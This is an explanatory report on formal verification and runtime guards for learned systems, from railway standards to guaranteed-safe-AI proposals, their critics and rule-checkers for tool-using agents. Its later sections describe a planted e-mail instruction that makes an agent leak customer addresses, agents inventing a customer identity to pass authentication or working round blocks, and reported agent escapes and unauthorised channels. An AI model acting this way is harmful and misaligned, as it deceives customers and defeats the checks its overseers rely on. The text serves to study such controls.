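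The calculation also assumes that test conditions match those in service and that nobody changes the network. Boucault and colleagues would require railways to monitor accuracy over time, because cameras age and the system, unlike an interlocking program, can become less accurate when its surroundings change. They would also require that investigators can reproduce the system's behaviour after an accident, which means recording its inputs and keeping the exact version that was running. They have not settled whether learning must stop before the train enters service.

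### What the railway standards say

According to Henon, EN 50128 and its successor EN 50716 require each part of the software to match a detailed specification. A trained network has no such specification. In 2022, Seisenberger and colleagues concluded that the European standards of the time could not be used to certify AI-based subsystems in general.

EN 50716's table of software architecture techniques marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "Not Recommended" at all four safety integrity levels, though a developer may still use them after documenting the reasons. For software without a safety integrity level, the table makes no recommendation either way. The same table recommends safety bags at all four levels, so the standard is more favourable to a written checker than to the network it checks.

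An annex lists four problems that neither existing techniques nor those under development are sure to solve:

- The training data may not be complete and accurate enough.
- Engineers cannot see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests cover.
- It is hard to confirm that the network has learned the intended function.
- Small changes to a picture can completely change the result, because the network learns statistical correlations and not causes.

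The second point is too pessimistic for small networks, because verification tools have proved properties of the ACAS Xu prototypes. The first and third apply directly to obstacle detection, where better provers would not help if there is no property to prove.

The standard's position is unlikely to change soon. A draft amendment from April 2026, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI, including AI tools that help engineers develop software, but no new technical requirements. EVS, the Estonian standards body, explains in *Railway Applications* (2026) that there are still no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical railway systems. The draft's catalogue entry gives April 2027 as the publication date. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical.

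## General AI agents: proposals for formal guarantees and their critics

Railways can keep learned components away from safety-critical functions because each component has a narrow job. A general AI *agent* has no narrow job, because its users decide its goal. It is a language model that works towards that goal by calling *tools*, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a database. Some researchers want mathematical guarantees even for such systems.

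An imaginary agent that handles a company's refunds is a useful test of the proposals for formal guarantees. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and changes the company's database.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check. An interlocking proof has the same three parts: a model of the track and trains, a list of safety properties, and a prover.

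A small version for the refund agent fits in a few lines. For each order, let $P$ be the amount the customer paid and $R$ the total refunded so far. The specification is $R \le P$. According to the world model, a refund of $r$ changes $R$ to $R + r$. If the database accepts only refunds with $r \le P - R$, the verifier has to prove

$$R \le P \,\land\, r \le P - R \;\to\; R + r \le P$$

This is an inductive invariant, and it holds however the agent picks its refunds.

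The world model is already wrong if two copies of the agent work at the same time. Suppose a customer paid £100 and has had no refund. Both copies read $R = 0$, each approves a refund of £60, and the company pays out £120. Each check was correct when made, but the model doesn't allow for $R$ changing between the check and the payment. A database can prevent this by locking the order's record during both steps, much as an interlocking locks the points before it clears a signal, but the model then has to include the lock.

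Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate those effects where possible. For $R \le P$, the model must cover every program and person able to change either number, but not how customers feel about their refunds. A broader specification, such as "the agent never harms a customer", would need a model of customers too. For human behaviour, they suggest listing what people might do, without probabilities, and checking the specification against every item. The Danish models treated route requests this way.

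The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
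| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The refund rule belongs in the middle column of the second row. A strong proof of a modest specification is much easier to get than a modest proof of a strong specification.

Since the world model may be wrong, the guarantee should reflect that risk. Suppose the chance that the model fails at any step, given that it has held so far, is at most $\varepsilon$. A specification proved for $n$ steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least

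$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the agent makes 1,000 changes a day, this gives about 69% for a year. Raising it to 99% would take an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 36 million. Someone has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from experience or expert judgement, as on the Flushing line, because the proof does not provide it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup that takes over when the two don't match. For the refund agent, the backup can simply be a queue of requests for human staff.

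### The claim that proof is the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled *AGI*, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. They believe engineers can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define exact limits on what an AI may do. The AI can remain inscrutable because it has to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. A small trusted proof checker, like the one RATP uses, could then control a very capable AI.

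Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people are extremely confident of safety beforehand, and their word "only" applies to the second. Both also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which describes another possible route to a guarantee: extracting an understandable procedure from a trained network and proving properties of that procedure directly.

### Whether the world can be modelled precisely enough

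What software engineers usually prove is much more modest. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Dickson concludes that proofs apply to symbols, and that for the physical world they can at best offer guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

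Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that people cross millions of bridges every day with justified confidence. Engineers have precise rules for safe bridges, and a computer could prove that a new design follows them. SafeCap similarly proves that British site data follow signalling principles. But such a proof shows that a design is safe only if the rules are right, and the rules took time to develop. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. Nobody has comparable experience of rules for AI agents, and the agents change with every new model.

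Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

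An unsigned comment on Dickson's post defends the 2024 paper by pointing to its narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The defence is fair for only part of the paper. Another of the paper's examples is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to this example because it would need a model connecting molecular structure to disease. A list of forbidden pathogens avoids the problem by replacing "harmful" with something a machine can check, but it does nothing about unlisted pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a substitute measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against it.

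Even a perfect model needs data about where things stand at the start. Dickson notes that Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. Omohundro's answer is that one can prove facts about a system without simulating it. For a weight of mass $m$ on an ideal spring of stiffness $k$, the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes, where $v$ is the speed and $x$ the distance from rest. The weight can therefore never move further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from rest, however long it swings. Another commenter doubted that complex neural networks have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail but said that people can put constraints on it and prove that the system stays within them. The limit on refunds is a constraint of this kind. It works because $R$ is a number in a known place, and there is no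 such number for how badly an agent has misled a customer.

Another objection in the same discussion is that, even if a programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, it is unclear how anyone could prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact. Omohundro would instead prove that the servers withstand any request. A company could do that for its own database, but Omohundro expects the necessary changes to other databases only after large AI-powered attacks, and admits that an AI hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem.

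Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit is how the Flushing engineers found the gap between signal and detector. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might exist only in a form that nobody can audit, and a proof has to cover every possible plan, not just the one an attacker needs to succeed.

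Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. It may contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect it. At Waterloo, four unrecorded wires made an interlocking differ from its drawings. The 2024 paper proposes hardware that reveals tampering, which would help but doesn't exist for most systems. Two years later, the programme that Dalrymple had founded still listed the question as an open problem.

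### The steps before and after the proof

Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they divide safety engineering into eight steps and find that the three parts of guaranteed safe AI address only three of them. The examples in the table are for the refund agent.

| Step | Example | In the proposal? |
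|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Database, payment system, staff, customers | yes |
| 2. State what the system is for | Settle refund requests | no |
| 3. Analyse hazards | A thief writes in a customer's name | no |
| 4. Write safety requirements | Refunds never exceed payments | yes |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Show that they deal with every hazard | no |
| 6. Specify the design | Where the check sits and what happens to blocked requests | no |
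| 7. Build and verify | Prove that the check enforces the rules | yes |
| 8. Make the assurance case | Argue that all this is safe enough | no |

The refund rule fails at step 5 because a thief can collect a refund that doesn't exceed what the customer paid. The company could require refunds to go back to the original card, but that creates a new hazard if the customer has closed the card, so the analysis has to start again. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which removes one hazard but introduces others.

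According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at step 7, even though the industry uses very little formal proof. They attribute the failures that did cause accidents to step 5, often together with earlier steps. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. More proof would therefore strengthen the step that already works best in aviation. This argument applies less well to AI because, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, engineers don't understand how learned components work, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult as well.

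They acknowledge that the missing steps may be implicit in the proposal. It does say that society should decide which risks are acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation, and that outsiders should be able to challenge the assumptions. This would help with validation, but people can only discuss hazards that someone has already found.

General-purpose models make the early steps even harder, because a model's developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must carry out steps 1 to 5. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that the aim should be the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

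They prefer to put a simple, highly assured guard around the model, for tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. They compare the common practice of relying on adjustments to the model itself to a fox guarding a henhouse. Another of their reports, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), explains that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, so engineers must thoroughly understand the critical components. With a guard, the critical component is an ordinary program. The critics and the proponents thus largely agree on the architecture, but disagree about how much of the problem a formal proof solves.

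### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

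Fast progress in AI changed this plan. One part would have paid a team to train AI models for the programme's tools. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that ordinary commercial models were likely to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the competition to choose a team would probably have ended without a winner. The agency moved the £18 million to the tools themselves. It later cancelled a second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

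Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents.

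ARIA gave up gatekeepers for reasons of timing and politics before anyone had tested one on a large scale, so this change is not evidence that they fail technically. Cybersecurity is also a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the choice avoids the hardest modelling problems. One of the earlier projects, on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals while building its models.

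### Formal rules on tool calls

Other researchers have built small programs that check each of an existing agent's tool calls before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language in which a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a refund, the condition an amount above £500, and the response a request for staff approval.

Many of the experiments use τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies, which scores an agent by the final state of the database. The tools in such tests may carry out a forbidden call without returning an error, so an agent can appear to finish its task while breaking the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes four hand-written checks that block such calls. These sometimes raised the share of tasks the agent completed, because the blocked calls would have corrupted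 records beyond repair.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Agent-C, a system that replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. In closed domains, every action followed the rules and the agent became more useful. But enforcement can also prevent an agent from completing useful work. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) compared an agent that calls tools directly, one that plans first, and one that plans under policy checks. It describes a trade-off between safety and success that depends on the length of the task.

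Full compliance with the rules is weak evidence that a task ended safely. The survey finds that blocking individual unsafe actions does not reliably make the whole task safe. In capable agents, most violations came from what *The Verifier Tax* calls *integrity leaks*. For instance, the model makes up a customer's identity to pass an authentication check, or finds another unsafe way to proceed after a block. Like the false feed at Balasore, a made-up identity causes sound logic to act on a false input.

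The source of the facts therefore matters as much as the rules. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims, and decides within microseconds without calling a language model. *ActGov* (2026) also leaves the decision to fixed rules, but uses a language model to supply some of the facts, such as where a value in a tool call came from. If the model gets a fact wrong, the rules may approve a call that should be blocked. Even *NOMOS*, the stricter design, depends on the environment assumption that users don't lie about who they are.

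Some harms come from several calls that are each harmless. An attacker can hide an instruction in an e-mail that makes the refund agent look up a customer's address and send it to a stranger. Reading mail, looking up addresses and sending mail are all part of its job. A rule that could stop this has to cover the sequence:

$$U_i \land S_j \land i < j \;\to\; q_j \in A$$

Here $U_i$ means that the agent reads an outside message at step $i$, and $S_j$ means that it sends customer data to recipient $q_j$ at step $j$. The set $A$ contains the approved recipients. The rule would also block a legitimate reply to a customer who writes from a new address.

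*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests multi-step rules on recordings of earlier runs, including about 36,700 from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through planted instructions, and 483 attack chains from STAC, another collection. Using recordings makes large tests easy to run and repeat. But a recorded agent can't react to a block, so these tests cannot show whether a live agent would find a way round it.

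All such rules depend on every action passing through the gate, as a shield does. The designers of an agent with broad access to computers may not know all the ways it can act. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems among recent incidents.

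Other harms get through even though the gate checks the actions that cause them. If the refund agent politely tells a customer with a valid claim that they have none, it makes no forbidden change to the database. Blocking that message would require determining whether it is true, which depends on the company's policy and the customer's circumstances.

### When proofs are cheap

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proving but not with modelling and specification, at least not in time. Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has since passed that level, as the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, so proving is less often the bottleneck.

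Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove a property of 123 software libraries, and also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Much of this property is the same for every library, so nobody had to write down in full what each one is for. A library could therefore satisfy it and still produce the wrong output, such as turning every picture upside down.

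When proofs take little effort, engineers can also repeat them after every change, including late alterations like the one at Stockley Junction. Whenever a programmer changes the database, a company could prove again that its refund rules hold. Engineers could also plant hundreds of faults to see which ones the specification misses.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give an example from Anthropic in which an engineer asked a Claude model to translate the company's software kit for building agents into formal logic. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. In their view, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann agrees that people will have to audit these most carefully as AI takes over the proofs.

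There is much less evidence that AI can write the right specification. *NOMOS* outlines several ways to turn a company's written policy into rules for an agent. Engineers can write the rules by hand, which is slow. A language model can turn the policy into checklists, but in one such system another language model then judges each call. In more recent systems, a model translates the policy into program code or logical formulas, which a conventional program enforces.

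One of these systems rewrites its code until it passes a set of tests, but a language model also produces the examples behind those tests. Suppose a policy allows refunds "within 30 days". If the model counts from the order date when the company meant the delivery date, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake, and the tests won't catch it. The Paris metro's two translators have the same weakness. The researchers sensibly scored their system on separate tests written by people.

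Training a model to translate better poses a related problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accepting a formal statement as a correct translation if a prover can prove it and it is as useful in other proofs as the original. Provability alone is a poor test, because the false claim about $3^x = 5$ became provable only through a bad translation. Usefulness may catch such errors in mathematics, where many theorems depend on one another, but a refund policy has no such network of results.

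A more promising suggestion in the same paper is to have AI look for cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. For the refund policy, it could show a manager the case of a customer who ordered on 1 March, received the goods on 20 March and asked for a refund on 10 April, which is 40 days after the order but only 21 days after delivery. A manager who can't read logic can still say whether this customer should get the refund. The method finds the ambiguity only if at least one of the candidates matches what the manager meant.
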